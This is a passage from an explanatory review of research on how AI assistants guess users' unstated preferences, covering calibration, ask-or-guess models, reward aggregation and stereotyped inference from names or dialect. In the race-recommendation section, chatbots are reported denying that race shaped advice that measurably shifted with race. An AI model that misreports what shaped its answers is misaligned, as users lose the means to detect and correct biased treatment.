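| Found by looking for faults in answers | 21.5% |

Models did best on things that nearly everyone wants every time. They did badly on conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about visas or the weather, which users are least likely to think of. The overall figure was 25.1% on two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning.

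The guesses were also unstable. When the researchers changed which other requirements the prompt stated, the rate at which a model met an omitted requirement varied with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When they moved to a newer version of the same model, this rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write product descriptions that readers could skim. A user who relies on a model's good guess may therefore lose it when the model is updated, even if the prompt stays the same.

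Stating every preference doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when the prompt listed 19. Some requirements conflicted, and the models overlooked others. Newer models probably handle long lists better, but users still benefit from leaving out requirements the model would meet anyway.

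This experiment measured whether models follow what somebody considers good practice. Knowing what a particular user wants is much harder, and the experiment did not test it.

### Predicting one person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran that test on 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and views. They then completed several questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The original analysis used GPT-4o, but the researchers have since repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5. The model predicted each person's answers to 150 survey questions without seeing them. Two weeks after first answering, the participants answered the same questions again.

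| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

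Two of these rows are baselines. A prediction no more accurate than the most common answer contains no useful information about the individual, and a model can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. Demographic facts moved the model about a twentieth of the way from the first baseline to the second, even though the participants supplied those facts and the model did not have to guess them from a name or writing style. The interview and survey together moved it about two-thirds of the way.

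When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With a bullet-point summary in place of the transcript, accuracy was 68.7%, which is encouraging for assistants that save short notes about their users. The original words may still be slightly better. Kinzinger and Hartmann predicted the answers of 500 members of a German panel survey more accurately from a raw list of past questions and answers than from a written profile. This held for all three open-weight models they tested, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, when the models had all the available information.

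However, knowing someone's views did not help to predict what they did with money. Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview and survey missed by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. For an agent that spends a user's money, what the user says about themselves in conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what they would pay for.

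*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives more reason for caution, reporting 19 new studies with people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions. Predictions within that dataset had looked good. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that their average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% when people's own repeat answers were used to predict their original ones.

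On the new studies, giving models a person's long history hardly improved their predictions. Accuracy measures how close a prediction is to the person's actual answer, so predicting 6 when the person chose 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, models scored 0.748 with a person's full history, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between predicted and actual answers across people was only about 0.2, so the models were poor at predicting who would score higher than others.

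Park and colleagues may well have got more from personal information because their survey questions were closer in subject to what the participants had already told the researchers. The German panel fits this explanation, since its history and test questions came from one survey and the correlation reached 0.59. Better models are probably not the main reason, because replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised Park and colleagues' accuracy by about four points whether the model had rich information or only demographics.

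### Knowing a population is not knowing a person

An assistant can know exactly how common a preference is and still be wrong about many individual users. Suppose 60% of conference-goers prefer to arrive the evening before and the rest prefer to fly in that morning. An assistant that always books the evening flight is right for 60% of users. If it instead matches the population's split by booking evening flights for a random 60% and morning flights for the rest, it is right for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

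Park and colleagues found a similar split in real data between describing a group and predicting each person's answers. They compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey on 132 shared questions. The public survey described the group better than Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys did. On a typical question, about 7% of the survey's answers would have to change to match the participants' overall percentages, compared with 10.6% of the model's. But predicting the survey's most common answer for every participant was right only 56.3% of the time, while the model was right 71.8% of the time.

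With only demographic facts about a person, the model mostly falls back on its general guess. Its answers matched those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61% of the time. An assistant that claims to have tailored its answer to "a 45-year-old woman from Ohio" may have tailored it very little.

### Whether a model knows when it is guessing

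The rule for when to ask relies on the assistant's confidence being about right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the guesses it assigns an 80% probability are right.

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested models' calibration on real behaviour. Models predicted whether a person would like or dislike another reader's comment, given 3 to 72 of that person's earlier reactions on a Luxembourgish news site. The study used the probability a model gave to each option as its confidence.

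Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model, predicted people's reactions correctly 53.6% of the time. A simple formula based only on how often the person had clicked "like" before was right 59.0% of the time. Predicting a like every time would have done about as well, since 61% of all reactions were likes. The model's average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying its errors. The 8B model was more accurate than the 3B version but also more overconfident.

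An assistant like this would make the wrong decision about the flight with free changes, where the loss is 3 for a mistake and 1 for a question. At its average confidence of about 74%, the expected loss from booking is 0.8, so it would book without asking. At its true accuracy, the expected loss is 1.4, so it should ask.

Fine-tuning on other users' reactions raised accuracy to 75.8% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 20 percentage points to 0.6. Without this training, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 68.7%, though Schwager and colleagues could not see its probabilities. So past behaviour contains useful evidence about what a person will do next, but not every model can use it.

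Larger models may estimate their own confidence more accurately. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 assign a probability to each possible survey answer for 200 participants. These probabilities were well calibrated whether the model had an interview or only demographics, but with only demographics they were barely informative. On a scale where 0 means no better than using the whole sample's answer frequencies and 1 means perfect prediction, they scored 0.03 with only demographics and 0.28 with interviews and surveys.

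If it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Still, a model that reports 60% confidence when it has little information about a user's preference will at least ask when the stakes are high.

### When a prior is good enough to act on

A preference is easiest to infer when nearly everyone shares it. If 98 travellers in 100 want the same thing, the assistant can act on that preference without asking, even when booking a non-refundable ticket, which required 97.5% confidence in the flight example. Survey results probably understate how common such preferences are, because researchers choose questions people disagree about, not questions like whether travellers want enough time to change planes.

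Where people do disagree, the assistant needs personal history that bears on the choice. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four more. Predictions based on the interviews were most accurate for background and work, with 80% correct against 86% when participants retook the survey, and least accurate for confidence in institutions, with 61% against 74%. Someone's life story probably has little bearing on whether they want an aisle seat, but their last six conference trips are good evidence about the seventh, particularly if the same employer paid for all of them.

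On survey questions with two options, like the choice between an evening and a morning flight, Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys was right 83.8% of the time. If an assistant could predict a user's preferred arrival times that well, it should book the ticket with free changes, which required 67% accuracy, and ask about the non-refundable one. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 88.4% of the time, so even a recent saved answer to the same question might not be enough to book the non-refundable ticket without asking.

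Stable tastes are easier to predict. Park and colleagues divided their questions into thirds, using earlier estimates of how much people's real views change over two years. For the most stable third, the model was right 74.7% of the time and people repeated their own answer 81.7% of the time. For the least stable third, the figures were 68.8% and 74.6%. Relative to people's own consistency, the model did about equally well in each third, so its accuracy is partly limited by how changeable people are. If a user has chosen an aisle seat on every flight for five years, the assistant can safely choose one again. If the same user stayed in London for the weekend after last year's conference, the assistant should probably ask before booking the Sunday flight this year.

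## How the likeliest guess serves the majority and fails others

When an assistant acts on what 98 travellers in 100 want, it is wrong for the other two. These mistakes would matter less if they fell on different people each time, but preferences tend to go together. Someone on a tight budget probably wants the cheaper hotel, the bus from the airport and the connecting flight, so an assistant that always makes the most likely guess can get nearly everything wrong for the same few users.

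### A model with two groups of users

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this problem with a simple mathematical model. A request leaves open n preferences, each of which can be 0 or 1. A share α of users belong to a group that normally wants 0 on everything, and the rest belong to a group that normally wants 1 on everything. Each of a user's preferences then flips with probability p < 1/2. For a city trip, 0 might stand for the expensive version of each activity and 1 for the cheap one. A budget traveller who wants one very good dinner would have one flipped preference.

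The assistant knows α and p, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k of the n preferences, gets truthful answers, and guesses the other n − k. The user gains one point for each preference the result satisfies and loses one for each question, so their utility is U = n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses. To maximise average utility, the assistant should work out which group the user probably belongs to and guess that group's usual value for each preference it didn't ask about.

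Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority (α = 0.9) and nobody's preferences flip (p = 0). A single answer then reveals everything a user wants.

| Open preferences | No question: majority user | No question: minority user | No question: average | One question: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 27 | 29 |

Asking one question lowers every user's score by one point but prevents n wrong guesses for one user in ten, where n is the number of open preferences. It therefore raises the average score only if 0.1n is greater than 1. With three open preferences, the assistant should not ask, and every minority user scores 0. With ten, asking makes no difference to the average, and with 30, asking is better. If the minority were 1% of users, asking would raise the average only with more than 100 open preferences.

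In the tied case, asking takes one point from each of the nine majority users and gives nine points to the tenth. Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer asking or guessing, although guessing leaves a tenth of users with nothing.

### When answers say little about the user

Each answer is less informative when users' preferences sometimes differ from their group's. If 90% of users are in the majority and one preference in ten differs, a minority answer is as likely to come from a majority user with one unusual taste (0.9 × 0.1) as from a typical minority user (0.1 × 0.9), so it doesn't help the assistant guess the user's other preferences. In this model, a single question can be worth asking only if p, the probability that a preference differs from the group's, is smaller than the minority's share of users.

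Two minority answers in a row are better evidence than one, but with 30 open preferences, asking two questions gives an average utility of 24.57, just below the 24.60 from asking none. If only one preference in 20 flips, asking two questions is the best choice, with an average of 26.3 against 25.8.

Noise can make a question not worth asking even when the groups are the same size. With ten open preferences, one question is worth asking only if the noise level, p, is below a third. As p approaches a half, the two groups want almost the same random mix of things, so knowing a user's group hardly helps the assistant guess what they want.

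Part of the problem is that Park, Donahue and Raghavan's model lets the assistant ask only about single preferences. They assume this because a group may have no obvious name or users may not want to reveal something like their finances. If the assistant could ask what kind of trip the user wanted, and the answer identified the group, average utility in the example with 10% noise would rise from 24.6 to 26.

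### Giving more weight to users who do badly

To account for inequality, Park, Donahue and Raghavan replace average utility with a measure of welfare, W = E[Σ U^(1−γ)]/(1 − γ), where the sum covers all users. A higher γ gives more weight to users who do badly. The assistant maximises average utility at γ = 0 and the product of everyone's utilities at γ = 1. As γ grows without limit, only the worst outcomes count. In the example with three open preferences, the assistant should start asking once γ exceeds about 0.74.

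Caring about inequality also changes the guess. Suppose there are two equal groups and ten open preferences. Everyone in one group wants 0 on all ten, everyone in the other wants 1, and the assistant can't ask. If it guesses 0 for everything, half of users get all ten preferences met and the other half get none. If it guesses five 0s and five 1s, everyone gets five met. The average is the same, but an assistant that cares at all about inequality should choose the mixture. On a city trip, it might suggest some museums and some restaurants instead of a whole day of one or the other.

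The best number of questions can rise and then fall as γ grows. With two equal groups, 25 open preferences and 10% noise, the best number is four at γ = 2, six at γ = 5 and two at γ = 10. It rises at first because extra answers make the assistant less likely to put a user in the wrong group.

The fall is less intuitive. With ten open preferences, a user who answers nine questions and then gets a wrong guess on the tenth scores 10 − 9 − 1 = 0. With 10% noise, this happens to about one user in ten. If the assistant asks nothing and guesses five of each value, a user scores 0 only if all ten guesses are wrong, which happens about six times in a million. When γ is very large, avoiding zeros is all that matters, so the assistant should ask nothing. This result depends on a question lowering the score by as much as a wrong guess does.

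The researchers also tried a smaller penalty of 0.3 per question on real data from 5,000 people who had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. The program asked about the most informative kinds first and filled in the rest with the most likely values. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, while nine were best at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10.

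The figures of nine and ten are hard to reconcile with the test's setup. Everyone likes exactly two kinds, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed that the user liked none would make two mistakes and give every user a utility of 8. Asking all ten questions gives every user 7. The tenth question is also unnecessary, because the first nine answers determine the tenth. The high figures therefore probably come from how the program guessed, and the experiment is only weak evidence that fairness requires asking about everything.

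### How training merges people's preferences

An assistant can also acquire a bias towards common preferences in post-training. Developers often ask annotators to choose between two responses, and use these choices to train a reward model that scores each response. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. The usual method assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each response has only one score, so the method treats disagreement between annotators as noise.

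*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that when a response mentions the grant, each of the richer 80% of users loses one point and each of the other 20% gains ten. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but responses that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns in training to leave it out.

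Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough data, a single reward fitted to all annotators' preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The best-fitting scores make each response's average predicted win rate equal to its actual win rate. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the responses that win most often must have the highest scores.

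With only two possible responses, this favours whatever the majority prefers. With more, it can favour a compromise that few people particularly want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries get the highest score because they win about 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative. The paper also shows that the same ranking applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

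The medium summary leads by a tiny margin, but Halpern and colleagues point out that later training can turn a small difference in score into a large change in behaviour. They also mention the classic criticism of the Borda count, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both minorities and large subgroups among the possible losers.

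The scores also depend on which alternatives the annotators see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reversed the ranking of the other two. Adding near-copies of a response can have a similar effect. An assistant's default may therefore reflect how developers sampled responses as well as what people like.

More data of the same kind would not fix this. If annotators split evenly between two responses, anonymous comparisons can't show whether everyone is nearly indifferent or each half strongly prefers its own choice. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator reveal the mix of user types when one cannot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward models built for individuals or subgroups. Collecting varied preferences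 isn't enough if training still selects one of several acceptable answers, a problem *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the merged reward as belonging to a "mythical user" and prove that optimising for this user can leave real users' average satisfaction far below the best achievable. Their results concern the worst possible mix of preferences, so how much users of today's assistants lose remains uncertain.

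Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on data where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained it on either kind alone, the responses explained at least 77% of the variation in scores. When they combined the two without labelling which was which, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that the scores depended on context the model couldn't see. An assistant could in principle use the same information to find the defaults on which people disagree most, and ask about those.

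### Why results become more alike

If an assistant makes the same guess for everyone who leaves a preference unstated, their results will be alike in that respect even if their preferences differ. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this with preferences that follow a bell curve. Users decide how much to tell the AI system, and telling it more takes effort. Those close to the average say nothing and accept the default. Less typical users explain what they want, and the most unusual do the task themselves.

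In the paper's main illustration, the 61% of users within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average accept the default. Users just inside this range get the results that match their preferences worst, because they differ noticeably from the average but not by enough to make an explanation worthwhile. More unusual users get a closer match but spend more effort, so their total loss is still higher.

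Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the system, the results vary less than the users' preferences do. If developers then train the next system on these results, its default becomes harder to move away from, and the results can become even less varied. In their model, people who still do the work themselves stop this process from running to completion.

Evidence from real models points the same way but is harder to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of responses. But people have been making that comparison since Heraclitus, and without a matching set of human answers we can't tell whether the models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues also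 found that rewording the prompt, such as by telling the model it was a poet who avoided clichés, made responses less similar. Across 12 topics, the most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday requests. The responses differed in values, such as whether they were secular or traditional, and whether they emphasised self-expression or security. When the researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models, the models' English answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and covered only 41% of the human preference scores.

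This narrowness can affect training too, because annotators can't choose a kind of response that they are never shown. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four responses that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. The models could evidently write for other people, but did not do so by default.

Making an assistant fairer does not always make its results more varied. In the example with 25 open preferences, Park, Donahue and Raghavan found that the number of questions and the variety of results both rose and then fell as γ increased. An assistant that asks two questions can get only zero, one or two minority answers, so in this model it can produce at most three different results.

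### How far the model's assumptions hold

In the two-group model, the assistant knows how common each preference is. Suppose instead that it thinks the minority is 2% of users when it is actually 10%. With 30 open preferences and no noise, it values a question at 0.6 points when the true value is 3, so it doesn't ask. Without answers, it can correct its estimate only if users complain. Castro and colleagues found that when a system underestimates how common unusual preferences are, nearly all of the loss falls on the users who have them. Users with common preferences hardly benefit, because they would have accepted the default anyway.

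Real people also differ by degree instead of dividing neatly into two opposing groups. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, preferences formed a single peak around balanced responses, with many people some way off in each direction, so a default in the middle of such a distribution is slightly wrong for many users rather than completely wrong for a few.

A user can also share most of the majority's preferences but differ on one or two. Suppose there is only one group, and each of ten preferences has an independent 10% chance of being unusual. The likeliest guess is then right about everything for only 35% of users. Questions wouldn't help much, because an answer about one preference can't be used to predict the others. Each question would have a 10% chance of preventing a mistake and would carry a one-point penalty. These users would benefit more from an easy way to correct the result.

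The model also subtracts the same number of points from every user who is asked a question. If a question instead took four points from majority users and one from the 10% in the minority, the average loss would be 3.7 points. With 30 open preferences and no noise, the assistant would then not ask, to spare the majority, although each minority user would gain 29 points from being asked.

Finally, the model gives every wrong guess the same weight, although a rare need can be serious. Perhaps only one user in 100 has a dangerous nut allergy, but a mistake would do so much harm that an assistant ordering lunch should ask every user about allergies unless it already knows the answer.

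## Guessing from a name, a dialect or a stated identity

In the two-group model, the assistant could learn a user's group only by asking. In real conversations, users often give hints, such as a first name, a dialect, a mention of a festival or their age. The assistant can then shift its guess towards what its training text associates with such people, which is called stereotyped imputation. Unlike a single default for everyone, stereotyped imputation can give different results to people who made the same request.

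A hint about which group a user belongs to can sometimes improve the guess. A traveller who mentions using a wheelchair probably needs a hotel with step-free access, which the average traveller does not. The guess becomes unreliable when the hint is weak evidence of the user's group, or when the group is a poor predictor of the preference.

### From a cue to a changed answer

Suppose a man chats with an assistant about his hobby, designing clothes, and then asks how to spend a free evening in London.

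1. The model processes the hobby along with the rest of the conversation.
2. Its training text associates designing clothes with women, so its internal state moves towards the one it would have in a conversation with a woman.
3. Its suggestions change too, perhaps towards a spa and away from a football match.

The man sees only the suggestions. He does not know that his hobby affected them or what another user would have got, so he has no reason to correct anything.

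Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for the second step in three small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, a simulated user first stated a demographic group. In all of them, the user asked six times for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items were neutral, such as bread, and others were stereotypical, such as miso soup for Asian users. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to see which group the activations indicated.

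When users had not stated their race, the probe classed Gemma's user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked questions like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

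Stating an identity helped, but did not always prevent a wrong inference. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe assigned the wrong gender to Llama's users up to 38.6% of the time. With Gemma, the stereotypes had more influence than the stated identity for several groups, including non-binary and white users.

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. The researchers also added the words "I think the race of this user is" before taking their reading, which directs the model to the subject of race. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) went further and changed the activations to see how the answers were affected. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and two Qwen 3 models on pairs of conversations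 about the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained implicit cues to race, gender or age, and both ended with a request for five films.

Cues associated with Black users and with children significantly changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White users did not do so in any. Removing the race-related component from Qwen3-8B's activations reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by 9 to 13 percentage points. This is good evidence that the component affects the recommendations, though it may not represent race itself. If someone mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, and gets films about Black families, the model may be continuing the topic.

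Telling a model to ignore demographics worked less well than editing its activations, and with Mistral it sometimes pushed the films further towards the stereotype. By editing activations, Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer models back to an identity the user had stated. But when the user had stated none, steering towards "no information" generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

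### Recommendations that follow the user's race

An unwanted film suggestion does little harm, but *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) examined advice with higher stakes, on where to live and where to go to university. The researchers sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven chatbots, all since replaced by newer models. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some implied it by mentioning an organisation or interest associated with a racial group, some wrote in an associated dialect, and some gave no sign of it. The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in US government statistics.

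Stating a race had a large effect on the recommendations. Implying it through an organisation or interest had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect alone had little or none. The researchers also had each user ask afterwards whether their race had influenced the recommendations. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

| Model | User gave no sign of race | Model denied using race | Model said it had used race |
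|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1% | 15.1% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

Models' recommendations shifted with the user's race even when the models denied using it. When users had only implied their race, models acknowledged its influence at most 7.7% of the time. A user who suspects stereotyping therefore can't find out by asking the model. The denials may not be deliberate, since a model may have no reliable access to what produced its earlier answer.

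When users did not state their race, the models' advice resembled what they recommended to White users. White users therefore got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to disclose more to get advice that took their background into account. An assistant that avoids stereotyping by falling back on the average still favours the users who are closest to that average.

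### How much depends on the cue

In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI changed only the user's name and compared the responses. The study covered six models from around the time of GPT-4o, 66 tasks, two genders and four racial and ethnic groups, and it found subtle but systematic differences. OpenAI acknowledges that many users never give a name and that other information probably matters too, but it still included a test of this kind in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

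Names now look like one of the weaker cues. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o mini families. They collected more than ten million responses to questions about health, law, pay, politics and personal disputes, and made 24 comparisons between groups for each cue.

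| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) | 1 of 24 |
| Real chat history | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

The researchers suggest that models respond to a stated identity as if the user had asked them to use it. For example, when users gave their age, the share of answers telling them to see a doctor was on average over ten percentage points higher for older users than for younger ones, although doctors had checked that the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

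*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, alongside Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The study used 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice, designed so that the user's race and gender should not affect the answer. The cues were names, African American English, earlier chats, and notes in the assistant's memory such as "User is a Black male". In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues to race produced differences in opposite directions. For example, GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users when tested with one cue and to disadvantage them when tested with another.

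Part of the explanation is that models rarely infer race from many of these cues. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to name the race of users they had marked as Black, it answered "Black" 99.3% of the time for explicit notes, 9 to 36% for names, 9.7% for dialect and under 2% for earlier chats. The race a model inferred usually predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had tried to convey. When GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black rather than White, the salary it suggested shifted by about $1,240, but its health and legal advice did not measurably change.

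A user's dialect can also change a model's advice without the model inferring the user's race. OLMo never classed a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. It may have been reacting to grammar or formality. The result is the same for the person who writes that way, and a developer who only removed inferences about race would not remove the effect.

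In assistants with memory, a stored identity may matter less than a stored preference. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often recent Gemini, DeepSeek, Luna and Haiku models left out information that a user needed for a decision. The researchers added a line to the assistant's memory saying that the user spoke English as a second language, left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. They expected omissions to rise by at least ten percentage points for Gemini and DeepSeek. The largest rise was eight points, for Gemini when the user was described as a second-language speaker, and most rises were too small to distinguish from zero. A stored preference, by contrast, raised Gemini's omission rate from 16% to 64%. The test counted only omissions, so it doesn't rule out stereotyped choices of neighbourhood or film.

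### How 55 against 45 becomes 100 against 0

Suppose the assistant can tell from some cue which of two equally large groups a traveller belongs to, and the groups differ slightly in when they prefer to arrive for a conference. In the first group, 55% prefer the evening before, compared with 45% in the second. In both groups, the rest prefer the morning.

| What the assistant does | Evening flights, first group | Evening flights, second group | Users who get what they want |
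|---|---|---|---|
| Books the evening flight for everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Books each group's likeliest choice | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Chooses at random in each group's proportions | 55% | 45% | 50.5% |
| Asks about the flight | 55% | 45% | 100% |

If an assistant always chooses the option each group is most likely to want, a difference of ten percentage points in the two groups' preferences becomes a difference of 100 points in the options they receive. This satisfies only five more users in 100 than ignoring the cue does. The second group never gets the evening flight, although nearly half of them want it.

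The cue hardly affects whether the assistant should ask, either. If a wrong booking is a loss of L and a question is a loss of 1, an assistant that ignores the cue should ask when 0.5L exceeds 1, which means L is above 2. An assistant that uses the cue should ask when 0.45L exceeds 1, which means L is above about 2.2. The cue therefore makes a question unnecessary only when L is between 2 and about 2.2.

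All this assumes that the assistant identifies the group correctly. The group's most likely choice suits 54% of users if the cue is right 90% of the time, and 52% if it is right 70% of the time. Evidence about the individual is much stronger. Suppose a traveller's last choice matches the present one 80% of the time. If someone in the second group chose the evening flight last time, the chance that they want it again is 0.45 × 0.8 / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2), or about 77%. For someone in the first group it is 83%, so after one evening booking the assistant would guess the evening flight for both users.

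An assistant would have more reason to rely on differences between groups if they were larger. For many preferences they are probably small, since demographic facts barely improved predictions in Park and colleagues' survey experiment.

### Flattened groups

The example assumes that the assistant knows the true percentages, but language models may have a distorted picture of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models misrepresented groups and made their members seem more alike than they are. They also warn that prompting a model with an identity can treat that identity as what defines the person. They studied models as stand-ins for survey participants, but an assistant that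 guesses what "a user like this" wants relies on the same picture of the group.

Kantharuban and colleagues found that when users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's recommendations covered more than half, so such a narrow range was not inevitable. The models also gave stereotyped reasons for their university recommendations. When users differed only in dialect and all raised the same worry about costs, the explanations put more emphasis on part-time work for Black users and on lenient admissions for Hispanic users.

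### Telling personalisation from stereotyping

An assistant should not ignore identity. A student who says she is Black when asking about universities may well want to hear about historically Black ones, and ignoring what she said would give her a default answer that suits other students better. Kantharuban and colleagues accept this, but also point to the history of redlining, in which lenders and others denied services to Black Americans outside certain areas. An assistant that steers people towards neighbourhoods by inferred race could repeat part of that pattern without anyone intending it.

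Whether an assistant should use an attribute such as race or disability depends largely on whether it is relevant to the request and how the assistant learned of it. Using a wheelchair affects which hotels are suitable, but race should not affect what salary to ask for. "I'm Black and I'd like to live somewhere I won't stand out" is an instruction to take race into account, but the same user's name is not. Merely mentioning an attribute falls in between. Someone who gives their age in a question about unpaid overtime may just be telling their story, and the results of Weeber and colleagues suggest that models too readily treat such mentions as instructions.

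The cue must also be good evidence that the user belongs to the group, and belonging to the group must be good evidence of the preference. Some people object to being judged by group statistics even when the guess is right. A weak guess is more acceptable when the user can easily correct it. Someone who dislikes five suggested films can ask for five more, but someone choosing a neighbourhood may never learn which ones the assistant left out.

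One way to check an assumption is to consider whether the assistant could reasonably tell the user about it. The assistant can easily say "I've included some historically Black universities, since you mentioned being Black", and the user can easily correct it. Saying "I've assumed you are Black because of your name" would offend many people, which is a good reason not to act on that assumption silently.

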